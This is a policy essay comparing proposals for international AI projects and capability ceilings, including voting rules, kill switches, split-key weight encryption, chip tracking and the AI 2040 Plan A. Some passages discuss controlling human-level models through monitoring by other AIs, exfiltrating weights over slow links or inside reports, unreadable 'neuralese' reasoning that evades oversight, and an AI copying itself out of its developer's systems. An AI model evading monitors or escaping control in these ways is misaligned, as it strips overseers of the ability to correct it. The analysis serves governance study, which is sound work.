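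The original list of members, in August 1964, had nineteen countries. Their treaty, which the British government printed as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), divided an estimated cost of $200 million among them and gave each as many votes as its percentage share. The United States, represented by a private company called Comsat, had 61. Britain had 8.4, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each. Comsat also managed the system. As new members joined, everyone's share would shrink in proportion, but the newcomers could not hold more than 17% between them. The American share could therefore fall only to 61 × 0.83 = 50.6%, just enough to keep a majority.

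Important decisions needed more than a majority, though. For the choice of satellite type, the main budgets, large contracts and launches, the winning side needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. The United States started with 61 votes, so it needed 73.5. The other non-European members (Australia, Canada and Japan) had 8.5 votes between them, which would have brought it only to 69.5, so the European states could block a satellite if they voted together. If the members could not agree within sixty days on certain decisions about the first satellites, the margin dropped to 8.5 votes, exactly the number that Australia, Canada and Japan could supply.

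The permanent treaty, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), came into force in February 1973 and weakened the American position further. Each member's share now depended on how much it used the satellites. No single governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they held. With about twenty governors on the board, the others could in principle overrule the United States. Comsat also lost its job as manager. By 1996 it held only 19% of Intelsat, still the largest share, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

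Intelsat's founders hoped for a single global system, but they never banned others. Under the 1971 agreement, the assembly of member states could only make recommendations about a member's plans for separate satellites. The legal scholar Kenneth Katkin recounts that private competitors had become a serious challenge by the late 1980s. In 2000 Congress required Intelsat to privatise, which it did in July 2001. GAO reports that the new competitors had complained about Intelsat's advantages as an intergovernmental body, and that Intelsat's own decision makers wanted to move faster.

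Intelsat falls well short as a precedent for a capability ceiling. It had no power to stop rivals, and its members wanted the satellites up as soon as possible and never tried to hold their own technology back. MacAskill can still fairly cite it as evidence that the United States has accepted partners in a strategically important project and let them vote on some of its largest decisions.

### Who could start a larger run

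Votes in MacAskill's project would be proportional to shares. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders would have 15% together. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it split equally among them and half by population, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If states bought all the shares on offer and every state's shares carried votes, the main coalitions would have the following voting power.

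| Coalition | Votes | Ordinary decision | Two thirds of votes | Six founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | No | No |
| United States and all other founders | 67% | Passes | Yes, barely | Yes |
| United States and all non-founders | 85% | Passes | Yes | No |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | No | Yes |

The United States can win every ordinary vote by itself, and nothing can pass without it. The other founders have power over major decisions because those decisions need the support of at least six founders. Any four founders can therefore block one, although four of the smaller founders might hold only 7.5% of the votes between them. Without that requirement, the other eight could not block a major decision even if they all agreed, because they hold 15% of the votes and would need a third.

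The draft treaty omits the requirement that MacAskill states in the main text. It requires only two thirds of the vote share, so the United States, with 52%, would need another 14.7 points, which could come from any other members. It might not need even those, because companies may buy shares but get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77 points would carry votes, and the American 52 would be 67.5% of them, more than two thirds. States would have to buy more than one of the 23 points to prevent this. The draft doesn't specify whether the two thirds refers to all shares or only to those with votes. MacAskill presumably didn't intend the United States to pass major decisions alone, but a lawyer for the American government would notice that the wording might allow it.

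For a capability ceiling, the important question is which decisions count as major. The treaty lists nine:

- which company to hire
- limits on the values and loyalties developers may give the AI
- when to deploy a model
- whether to pass intellectual property to companies
- when to release model weights
- whether to refuse a willing new member
- whether an outside state is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
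- enforcement of the project's agreements

Neither starting a larger training run nor pausing one is among them, so both are ordinary decisions that the United States alone would make. It could order a pause over every other member's objections, or refuse one that they all wanted. The cap on outsiders also seems to be an ordinary matter, since MacAskill lets the project vary the threshold over time. If so, an American administration could raise the cap, or approve a large run by an American company outside the project.

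One clause might still hold the project back. It requires development to follow a "responsible scaling policy", which sets out the safety measures a developer needs before it trains or releases more capable models. Two thirds of the votes must approve the policy, so the United States could not adopt one without some support from others. Members could write a ceiling into it, for example by forbidding any run above a given size until the laboratory has met a relaxation condition. But deciding that the laboratory has met the condition is not on the list of major decisions, so it would need only a simple majority. Enforcement is on the list, so the other members could not enforce the policy against the United States with their 48%. The treaty also doesn't explain what happens if the members never agree on a policy.

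MacAskill's partners would have less control over what the project builds than Intelsat's partners had over what Intelsat built. This may be deliberate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day, which it says makes the plan easier to accept and less bureaucratic. But the size of the next training run is not really a day-to-day decision. The closest equivalents at Intelsat in 1964 were the choice of satellite and the budget for it, and the United States could not decide either alone.

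Adding "starting a training run above the agreed size" as a tenth major decision, and restoring the requirement for six founders, would fix this. Raising the ceiling would then need broad agreement, because either the United States or any four other founders could block it. The United States might refuse to join on those terms, but a proposal whose main benefit is the power to pause should not leave that power solely with the member most likely to gain from continuing.

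The American majority also would not shrink automatically, though it did in Intelsat. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends fixed voting shares, because after AGI a country might multiply its population very quickly, for instance with digital citizens, and take over any system that allocated votes by population. Members would negotiate permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. The decisions about a human-level ceiling would probably have been made by then.

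### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill's proposal would also give the founders some physical control. Half the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches. He intends the switches mainly as protection against an American takeover of the project, but they could also stop a training run. The proposal doesn't specify whether one leader could use them alone. If so, New Zealand, with perhaps 2% of the votes, could halt a run that the United States was entitled to start.

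A switch that shuts everything down is a crude way to enforce a capability ceiling. A government might use it if it believed that disaster was days away. It probably would not use it because a training run was 20% too large, since the shutdown would also stop the services that earned everyone money and make the next negotiation with the United States harder. MacAskill admits that the United States may not accept the switches. He mentions an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If each founder owned the chips on its own territory, the founders other than the United States could destroy half the project's computing power. Better algorithms would make up that loss in about seven months if they kept improving at the earlier pace.

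The other safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and divide control of them among the founders, so that at least six have to agree before anyone can read them. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. Let s be the key that unlocks the weights. The system chooses random numbers a₁ to a₅ and forms

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime number. It gives each founder one point on the curve: f(1) to the first, f(2) to the second, and so on up to f(9). Six points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so any six founders can work out s. Five points fit every possible value of s equally well, so five founders learn nothing.

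The split key works well for a finished model in storage. It does less to control training, because the chips need readable weights while they work. Six founders could refuse to unlock the current model as a starting point for the next, which would delay the developer and add to its expenses. But they could not use the key to prevent a run that starts from scratch, because it has no old weights to unlock. MacAskill adds the condition "if technically feasible", and he includes neither the split key nor the kill switches in the draft treaty.

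### Merging the companies

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, would start his version of a "CERN for AI" with the companies. A small coalition of companies and countries would grow until it became the leading developer. It would work on security first, because anything it invented before that would probably be stolen. It would need chips that resist tampering, very large data centres with the protection that only small government ones have today, and perhaps separate compartments for different algorithmic secrets, so that one leaker could not give everything away. The companies would then work on safety by testing one another's models for dangerous behaviour, using AI systems for safety research and agreeing on a joint scaling policy. They would pool their computing power and secrets only after that, to take AI well beyond human level, and would then distribute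 weaker versions of it around the world.

The plan sets no fixed ceiling, but the project might have to stop if the risk became too high. Before the big push, experts, governments and the public would discuss how much risk to accept. Brundage's example is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for reaching the next level of capability. If the members adopted a figure like that and demanded serious evidence, the project could be stuck for a long time, as MAGIC would be by its demand for proof of safety. A looser figure, or a more lenient way of estimating the risk, would barely constrain the project.

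The order of the steps is sensible, but the plan doesn't stop capabilities from advancing while the members work on security and safety. Brundage says explicitly that AI will keep improving during that time, so companies could separately reach or pass human level before the joint scaling policy exists. His proposed way of starting makes this more likely. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, the first might go up to 3%, and so on. No company would have to take a large risk alone, but nearly all frontier development would remain outside the project for much of the process. Competing with the project might also be legal in the early stages.

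If safety research falls behind, Brundage would have the project slow down, which he thinks would be much easier for a single leader than for a crowd of rivals. How much it could slow down would depend on the number and skill of the developers outside it. He also worries that a member with a secret project could vote to delay the joint one in order to catch up. For that reason, he suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random, who have no stake beyond wanting humanity to do well. This unusual method may be a good way to decide whether to raise a ceiling, because almost everyone else with a vote would stand to gain money or power from the decision.

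Brundage and the advocates of a ceiling disagree about where the danger lies. His plan depends heavily on relative capability. As long as the careful project has far better AI than anyone else, a reckless one cannot do decisive harm, and the leader can use its systems to protect everybody. Advocates of a ceiling think some absolute level of capability is dangerous whoever reaches it. Brundage takes this possibility seriously, citing the ability to design new biological weapons, and thinks defences outside AI could help. Loss of control is harder for his plan to address, because a lead over everyone else makes things worse if the leader's own system is the one that can no longer be corrected.

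The same difference affects what the project would regulate. Brundage compares his plan with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for an Atomic Development Authority, and admits that it might fail in the same way. He is somewhat hopeful because companies, not armies, developed AI first and because the supply chain for advanced chips is so concentrated. The Baruch Plan would have brought all nuclear fission under control or inspection, but Brundage wants to cover only the most capable AI systems. Less capable models stay far behind the project as long as it keeps advancing. If it stops at a ceiling, they gradually catch up, and the members would have to regulate more and more of them.

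### A laboratory shared by the United States and China

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose that the two governments jointly own the world's best AI laboratory. They start from the rivalry between the two countries, which MacAskill and Brundage both leave for later. They think a race for AI is dangerous even before anyone wins it, because a country that is falling behind may expect its rival to become militarily unbeatable, and so has a reason to attack while it still can.

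They reject disarmament on economic grounds. A state that gives up missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but a state that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines, inventions and wealth it would have brought. This is a good argument against giving up AI, but a weaker one against a ceiling at human level that would let states keep very capable systems and most of the civilian uses people now have in mind. The authors might answer that the largest benefits lie above that level, but most of the dangers they describe lie there too.

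Their alternative depends on the fact that software is easy to copy and one country's use of a model doesn't limit another's. A leader could therefore let its rival catch up at once by sending it the weights. But each side would have to trust the other not to send an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib would solve this by merging leading laboratories from both countries, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the merged laboratory the world's best researchers and largest stock of chips. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs models after training, roughly equally, since the same model is much less useful to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies.

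The laboratory contains no ceiling, and nobody else has to stop training. It could not easily adopt a ceiling either, because its members feel safe only while it leads. Let J be the capability of the joint laboratory's best model, and let S be the capability of the best model that either country has in secret. Each government can see J but has to guess at the other's S. It feels safe if it is confident that

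J ≥ S

and the way to make it confident is to keep J as high as possible. A secret project would then have to beat the best-funded laboratory in the world, with fewer people and fewer chips. Now suppose the members freeze J at an agreed ceiling. S can keep rising. A hidden laboratory with a tenth of the effective compute would catch up in about two years from better algorithms alone, at the earlier pace, even if it never bought another chip. From then on each government would need to know what the other was doing in secret, which is the problem the joint laboratory was meant to remove.

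The hidden laboratory would probably need less than two years, because both governments would have the joint model and their researchers would know how it had been built. Goldstein and Salib treat leaks between the two sides as a benefit, since the aim is for both to advance together. Under a ceiling, the same leaks would give each side a model at the limit and the knowledge to improve it.

Private companies could also undermine the proposal, which leaves Google, Anthropic and their Chinese competitors free to keep developing AI. If one of them overtook the joint laboratory, its home country would pull ahead of the other. To prevent this, the two governments would have to keep outspending the leading companies or ban them from developing frontier AI. Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to be more careful about safety because it would not be racing against the other superpower. That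 is plausible, but the laboratory would still have to race against companies in both countries.

Splitting inference compute would do more to support a ceiling than the laboratory itself. By the Oxford Blueprint's estimates of computing capacity, an equal split would leave each country with 45% of the world's total, and the United States would have to give up two fifths of what it has. It's hard to imagine Congress agreeing. If it did, each side would have to keep a running count of the other's chips. Most chips that run models can also train them, so inspectors would need much the same records to enforce a compute cap.

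## Several developers under one verified limit

If two governments can count each other's chips, they may not need to share a laboratory. Even MAGIC's members would have to monitor every large data centre outside the laboratory to make sure nobody was training a forbidden model there. Inspectors who can do that could also monitor a few companies that are allowed to train models up to the ceiling. The limit would then depend on shared rules and inspection, and a shared laboratory would be an additional thing to negotiate, pay for and guard.

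### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed plan of this kind. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In *AI 2040*, Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors describe, year by year, what they think governments should do instead of racing. In the new scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

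The United States and China begin the deal by halting large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029. The deal is meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Monitoring devices there show each government what the other's chips are doing. Alexander expects the devices to take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), writing up an *80,000 Hours Podcast* interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware cost at a few billion dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% on the price of each new data centre.

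OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other developers stay in business. From the early 2030s they train new models under a "moving capabilities ceiling", which the US and Chinese governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops at about the level of the best human experts. Companies can sell access to these models, and billions of copies work on alignment.

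The authors chose that level because models there would be similar enough to today's that current alignment methods would partly work. If those methods fail, the plan relies on control. The models stay inside guarded data centres, AIs from other companies and countries monitor them, and people investigate anything suspicious. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

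At least one of these safeguards looks weaker than Alexander suggests. He writes that the data centres' connections would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. The project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* sets the limit at about one megabyte per second, or 32 terabytes a year. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take 12 days to copy out if nothing else used the connection. Only a model several hundred times larger would take decades. Everything that leaves also goes into a public record, which would help, but the transparency plan warns that somebody could hide weights inside ordinary reports. The governments could choose a lower limit, but that would slow the open research that much of the plan depends on.

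### What counting chips can achieve

According to Alexander, the authors estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and many of the rest can be found through sales records. The authors assume that a hostile government hides the remaining 1.5% and trains the most dangerous AI it can. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of them cites a colleague's median estimate that a well-run Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. The 0.5% is what one project could gather, while the 1.5% includes every untraced chip.

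In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, so the covert project's half a per cent would be a million. At the 40% efficiency assumed for MAGIC's threshold, a million H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes and MacAskill's 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. Chip tracking at this level of accuracy could not enforce either cap against a government determined to cheat. It could keep that government's project far behind, which is its purpose in Plan A.

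Alexander says the authors expect a hidden project to need more than a decade to overtake everyone else. This depends heavily on algorithms. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the scenario has the world's computing power grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. A project that began with a two-hundredth of the total and never got another chip would then have a 20,000th. Suppose one legal developer uses a twentieth of the world's chips to reach the ceiling. It has 1,000 times as many as the hidden project, which can make up the difference only with better algorithms. If their efficiency doubles every seven months, as before, the time needed is:

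t = 7 months × log₂(1,000) ≈ 70 months

That is just under six years. If regulators halved the rate of algorithmic progress, it would be nearly twelve. The hidden project would also lose chips as they wore out, but it could benefit from whatever the legal developers published. So the ceiling holds for a decade only if governments slow algorithmic progress as well as count chips. The plan is for most progress during the deal to come from adding chips, because a building full of chips is much easier to guard than an idea.

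### Open research and many companies

The plan would make nearly all AI research public, including code, algorithms and experimental results, and outsiders could buy time on the research machines. Only the model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details would stay private.

Open research weakens the incentive to race. The transparency plan gives the example of "neuralese", in which a model reasons in a form that people cannot read. Many researchers would rather avoid it, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the better ways to catch misbehavior. Each company researches it anyway, in case a competitor develops it first. If all research were public, each company could see that nobody else was trying, and any company that succeeded would immediately have to share the method with its competitors.

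This partly answers the best argument for MAGIC's monopoly, which is that competition pressures laboratories to drop safer designs. But being first can still be worth a lot, even if everyone copies you a few months later. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post reports that Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress must come from regulation. Openness also weakens the commercial incentive for safety research, since competitors would get the results free too. The authors propose large subsidies to make up for this.

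They favor openness mainly because they expect regulators to make bad decisions without it. If research is secret, the only experts who understand the latest models work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate. Publishing it lets academics and rival companies point out mistakes. It also lets each country regulate its own companies while the others check, so nobody has to set up a global regulator. Kokotajlo separately objects to monopoly, which he calls "terrible" because of the power it would give a few people.

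The closest the authors come to considering MAGIC is an option called "algorithmic security". All frontier research would take place in a sealed data centre, where researchers and auditors would live, unable to leave or send information out. Only model weights would leave the site, to go to the data centres that serve customers. Several companies could share the site, so this is not quite a single project. These are the authors' rough guesses for this option and for a middle option in which auditors publish edited reports:

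| | Open research | Edited reports | Sealed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress that leaks | 67% | 47% | 14% |
| Model weights that leak | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Total progress a hidden project could use | 38% | 24% | 7% |
| Safety-relevant information that reaches outsiders | 90% | 40% | 0% |

The third row is the average of the first two, assuming that algorithms and training compute each account for half of all progress. By these numbers, open research gives a hidden project more than five times as much help as a sealed site does. The authors accept this because they fear bad regulation more than hidden projects. Someone who feared hidden projects more would choose the sealed site, which is already fairly close to a single project. *Five counterintuitive insights* notes that separate national regulators could hardly coordinate if their information had to stay inside the site,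 so the site would probably need a common regulator too.

### Who decides what is too dangerous

Somebody has to decide when to raise the ceiling and which training methods count as breaking it. In an example from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

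*AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly an agreement, because it lacks the procedure for settling disputes that treaties between rivals usually include. The rivals could only protest or destroy each other's data centres. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated adding more structure, would gladly accept a better design, and still thought the plan much safer than no deal.

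That is probably right, but the missing procedure matters more for a ceiling than for most kinds of regulation. Both governments have to agree to raise the ceiling, so if they disagree, it presumably stays where it is. But in the example, the Chinese company's method is legal until the two presidents agree to ban it, so a country that wanted faster progress could simply prolong the negotiations. The governments could prevent this by forbidding new training methods until both had approved them, though companies would then spend a lot of time waiting.

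Another critic, commenting on the launch post, doubts that regulators could keep up under any procedure. The critic imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about new training data that makes its model a little smarter, while the American agency's 200 staff are also handling complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time anybody acts, companies in several countries have copied the method. The critic thinks this kind of regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and would rather dismantle the factories that make the chips. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Slowing progress by a factor of two would still be useful, because it is the difference between six years and twelve in the calculation above.

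According to *Five counterintuitive insights*, a great deal depends on getting these decisions right. It estimates that a well-run ten-year Plan A has a 95% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 50% for a ten-year slowdown that relied on harsh compute caps alone and 20% for no slowdown. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic, and sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

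### If the deal breaks

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that *AI 2040* itself gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year, and the agreement would have roughly a one-in-four chance of lasting twenty years. That is why *AI 2040* argues against staying at the ceiling for long. Alexander cites as a precedent New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026.

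According to Rodriguez and Cox, the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. But the date in the scenario comes partly from the politics of maintaining a treaty. Officials who expected the treaty to fail soon would be tempted to decide that the relaxation condition had been met.

A collapse would also be more dangerous than having no deal in the first place was, because companies would have added many more chips in the meantime. Forethought calls these chips "dry tinder". In the scenario, the world has about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. Forethought estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (5² = 25 times faster) and about 14 hours in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times faster).

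Under a proposal called "mutually assured compute destruction", the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side's chips would stop working unless the other government kept sending encrypted permission. If either side cheated, both would lose their new chips and go back to older ones kept in storage, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal.

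Forethought doubts that a government would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks. Here the side that discovers cheating has to attack, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return, along with the robots and factories that by then make up most of its economy. China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because enforcing the deal would take it from about half of America's computing power to a tenth. Forethought reports that the scenario gives the United States 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%, but that the United States has 80% of the stored chips and China 8%.

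Forethought would start the other way round, by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. The drawbacks are that software leaks to hidden projects and that companies would have less computing power for safer but less efficient designs. But this order is easier to reverse, because governments could allow more chips if the freeze proved a mistake, whereas few would agree to destroy chips they already had. It therefore seems better for a ceiling that has a fair chance of collapsing.

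### Inspectors before a laboratory

Under Plan A, American and Chinese auditors check each other, much as American and Soviet inspectors did under nuclear arms treaties, and there is no central inspectorate. Other supporters of binding limits want an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set up before anyone spends money on a "CERN for AI".

They argue that if governments built a CERN for AI, it would realistically be a catch-up laboratory, probably two or three generations behind the leading companies. It would do little for safety because the companies ahead of it would carry on. A CERN that improved safety would require a pause and a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors. Founding a new agency is much easier than persuading rival executives to merge their companies. On this view, governments should agree on a few red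 lines now, set up an inspectorate to check compliance, and leave the technical details for later.

The argument about the two kinds of CERN is persuasive, and the European plans support it. The claim that treaties come before institutions is true in some cases. For example, states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and its inspectorate opened in 1997. The IAEA is a poor example, because it began work in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it most of its present inspection duties. Governments could reasonably start an AI inspectorate before agreeing on a ceiling, and have it practise by checking compliance with voluntary or national rules.

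The nuclear treaty also let five states keep their weapons, and the IAEA's main job is to check that other states do not build any. An AI ceiling would have to bind the leading AI states first. An agency that could inspect Brazil thoroughly but could inspect the United States and China only with their permission would be almost useless for this purpose, which is a good reason to begin with mutual inspection between those two. Like Miotti's ban, an inspectorate would not produce the safety research needed to raise the ceiling, so that research would have to come from the companies or from a laboratory that governments added later.

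### A company that anyone can buy into

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) also proposes keeping AI development in companies, but with many more owners. One or more AGI companies, probably American, would sell shares to investors worldwide, including governments that the United States regards as rivals. The companies would follow their host government's rules, and that government would promise not to nationalise them. In one version, a single country could own up to 20%. Some shares might carry 1,000 votes each and others only one, and governments could offer the 1,000-vote shares only to citizens of countries that had accepted a common framework for responsible AI. That framework could include a ceiling, though Bostrom does not propose one.

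Bostrom's case against a CERN for AI is mostly practical. It would need enormous sums of public money, take years to negotiate and probably work more slowly than a company. Its international staff would make espionage very hard to prevent. Above all, it would need a ban on rival projects, and Bostrom sees little political will for one. He suggests that if the will did appear, countries might be just as ready to stand aside for a company in which they owned shares. He admits that China might find it easier to give way to a joint public project than to an American firm.

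Bostrom thinks Intelsat was closer to the right model, because its members invested money and expected a return, though the Soviet Union still set up a rival, Intersputnik. He prefers a company because private investors would have their own reasons to resist a government that tried to seize it. Company law also already exists, and courts know how to apply it. He expects an IAEA-style agency to take many years, perhaps decades, whereas open investment could start immediately.

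One reader of Plan A argued that no government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies, so a deal with China is incompatible with private AI companies. Bostrom's comparison with the arms industry suggests otherwise. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman are private companies, but the American government controls them closely through contracts, security clearances and inspectors in their factories. Bostrom also thinks, however, that AI companies might be easier to nationalise than arms makers, because they will have huge profits and few employees to defend them.

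Open investment includes no capability ceiling unless governments add one. The host government could forbid more advanced models until a company met certain safety standards, and it could lift the ban at any time. Bostrom doesn't take a position on whether there should be one company or several. But he says that close competitors are a problem if the leader may need to pause, and that a government could then license only one company.

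One of his devices for protecting investors would suit a ceiling well. Each of M countries would hold a key and send regular signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while at least N messages arrived. The number of countries needed to stop them is then:

k = M − N + 1

With nine countries and N = 4, any six countries could halt the data centres, but no single country could. This would avoid the problem in MacAskill's plan, where one small founder might be able to stop everything.

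The investors would be harder to reconcile with a ceiling. Bostrom wants powerful people in many countries to own shares so that they will resist attempts to seize the company. A ceiling would forbid the company's next and most valuable product, so the same people would have good reason to resist the ceiling too.

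## No frontier project until the science exists

Most of the plans so far let a treaty laboratory, a group of states or several inspected companies keep training AI at or near the ceiling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thinks nobody should. It did technical alignment research for years before turning towards policy and public communication in 2023. MIRI (2025) wrote on its blog that if governments moved all frontier development into one tightly controlled international project and banned it everywhere else, by far the most likely result would be that everybody dies.

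### A laboratory of alchemists

*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* sets out the reasoning on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The article begins with a premise MAGIC's supporters would accept, that a shared laboratory needs a worldwide ban on everyone else because its researchers wouldn't have enough time without one. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China that bound nobody else might last a couple of years.

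So the ban is what stops the race. Once it is in force, the laboratory is the only place where anyone could legally build superintelligence, and MIRI sees the laboratory as the main remaining danger. Pooling the world's researchers would not help, because none of them has the necessary knowledge. As the book's website puts it, an international collaboration of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any more than a single alchemist can. CERN's physicists could use a well-tested theory to decide what to build, but according to Barnett and Scher, alignment researchers lack even a theoretical roadmap for solving their known problems with confidence.

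Physicists at CERN have turned lead into gold, in tiny amounts, by colliding lead nuclei. They could do it because nuclear physics existed by then, which supports MIRI's view that the science has to come first. But that science came from experiments, so the comparison works well against a project that sets out to build superintelligence with today's methods, but less well against one that studies weaker systems to find better methods.

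### The exemption dilemma

Opponents of MAGIC's exemption from the compute cap have a related argument:

1. Training above the cap is either safe or unsafe.
2. If it is safe, other states will want to do it too, for important projects of their own, and nobody has a good reason to stop them.
3. If it is unsafe, it is unsafe for the exempt project as well, because an uncontrollable system is uncontrollable whoever built it.
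4. So wherever governments set the cap, they should not exempt anyone.

A ban with no exceptions, even for curing cancer, would also be easier to defend in public.

The third premise is too simple, because risk can depend on how a project works as well as on what it builds. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) identifies seven features that could reduce the risks of a project under the US government, and an international one could presumably adopt similar features. A careful laboratory can guard its weights, keep out people who would misuse them and stop when a test goes badly. These precautions help a great deal against theft and misuse, but they help less against loss of control if nobody knows which test would reveal the problem.

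The number of attempts matters too. Suppose each developer working above the cap has a chance p of causing an irreversible disaster. If these chances are independent, n developers together run a risk of

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 10%, ten companies together run a 65% risk of disaster, while one laboratory runs a 10% risk even if it is no more careful. The real gap is smaller because developers with similar methods would tend to fail together. With p = 95%, ten companies make disaster practically certain, but one laboratory still runs a 95% risk, so limiting the work to one place hardly helps.

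MIRI could answer that this is the wrong comparison, because under a worldwide ban the alternative to one laboratory is none. But having no laboratory is also risky. The ban might fail before anyone has worked out how to build superintelligence safely, and the race would start again. Suppose the chance of that is 50%, and ten developers then race at 10% each:

- Without a laboratory, the total risk is 0.5 × 65%, or about 33%.
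- If a laboratory with a 10% risk of its own speeds up the science enough to halve the ban's chance of failing first, the total is 10% + 0.9 × 0.25 × 65%, or about 25%.
- If the laboratory only reduces that chance from 50% to 45%, the total is about 36%, and the world would be better off without it.

The inputs are invented, but the example shows that it matters how dangerous the laboratory is and how much it speeds up the science. MIRI thinks the laboratory would be extremely dangerous and would contribute very little to the science. If both are true, the dilemma's conclusion follows even though its third premise is too simple.

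Experts disagree widely about the danger. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of the chance of catastrophe, including 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" from Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts it at 10% to 20%, says that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. These estimates also concern AI in general, not one careful laboratory. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. That is a good reason to stop the companies, but in the example above, a 10% risk doesn't settle whether to allow the laboratory.

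Another reply is that the project could work at the ceiling and never above it. If the same ceiling applied to everyone, the project would have no exemption and the dilemma would not affect it, though there would be less reason to allow only one project. Alternatively, governments could set everyone else's cap well below the danger point, because inspectors miss things and algorithms improve, and let a closely supervised laboratory use some of that margin. This is a sensible reason for an exemption that the dilemma does not cover, but nobody knows where the danger point is. MIRI also doubts that officials would keep refusing to go further, and cites the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters.

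Finally, some safety research may need capable models. Under Plan A, for example, billions of copies of human-level AI would work on alignment. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early human-level systems might not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable systems would be more dangerous to create. People would also have to align the first systems, or at least control them well enough to get useful work out of them, before trusting the results. This argument is a good reason not to rely on the plan alone, but it doesn't show that researchers could learn what they need from today's models. Some failures may appear only in more capable ones.

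### The Halt

Barnett and Scher's plan has two parts. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They could do this without agreeing on how large the risk is. They would then use the Off Switch to carry out a "Halt". This might begin with an emergency, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's computers. A pause of months or years would follow, and then a moratorium that might last for decades or centuries.

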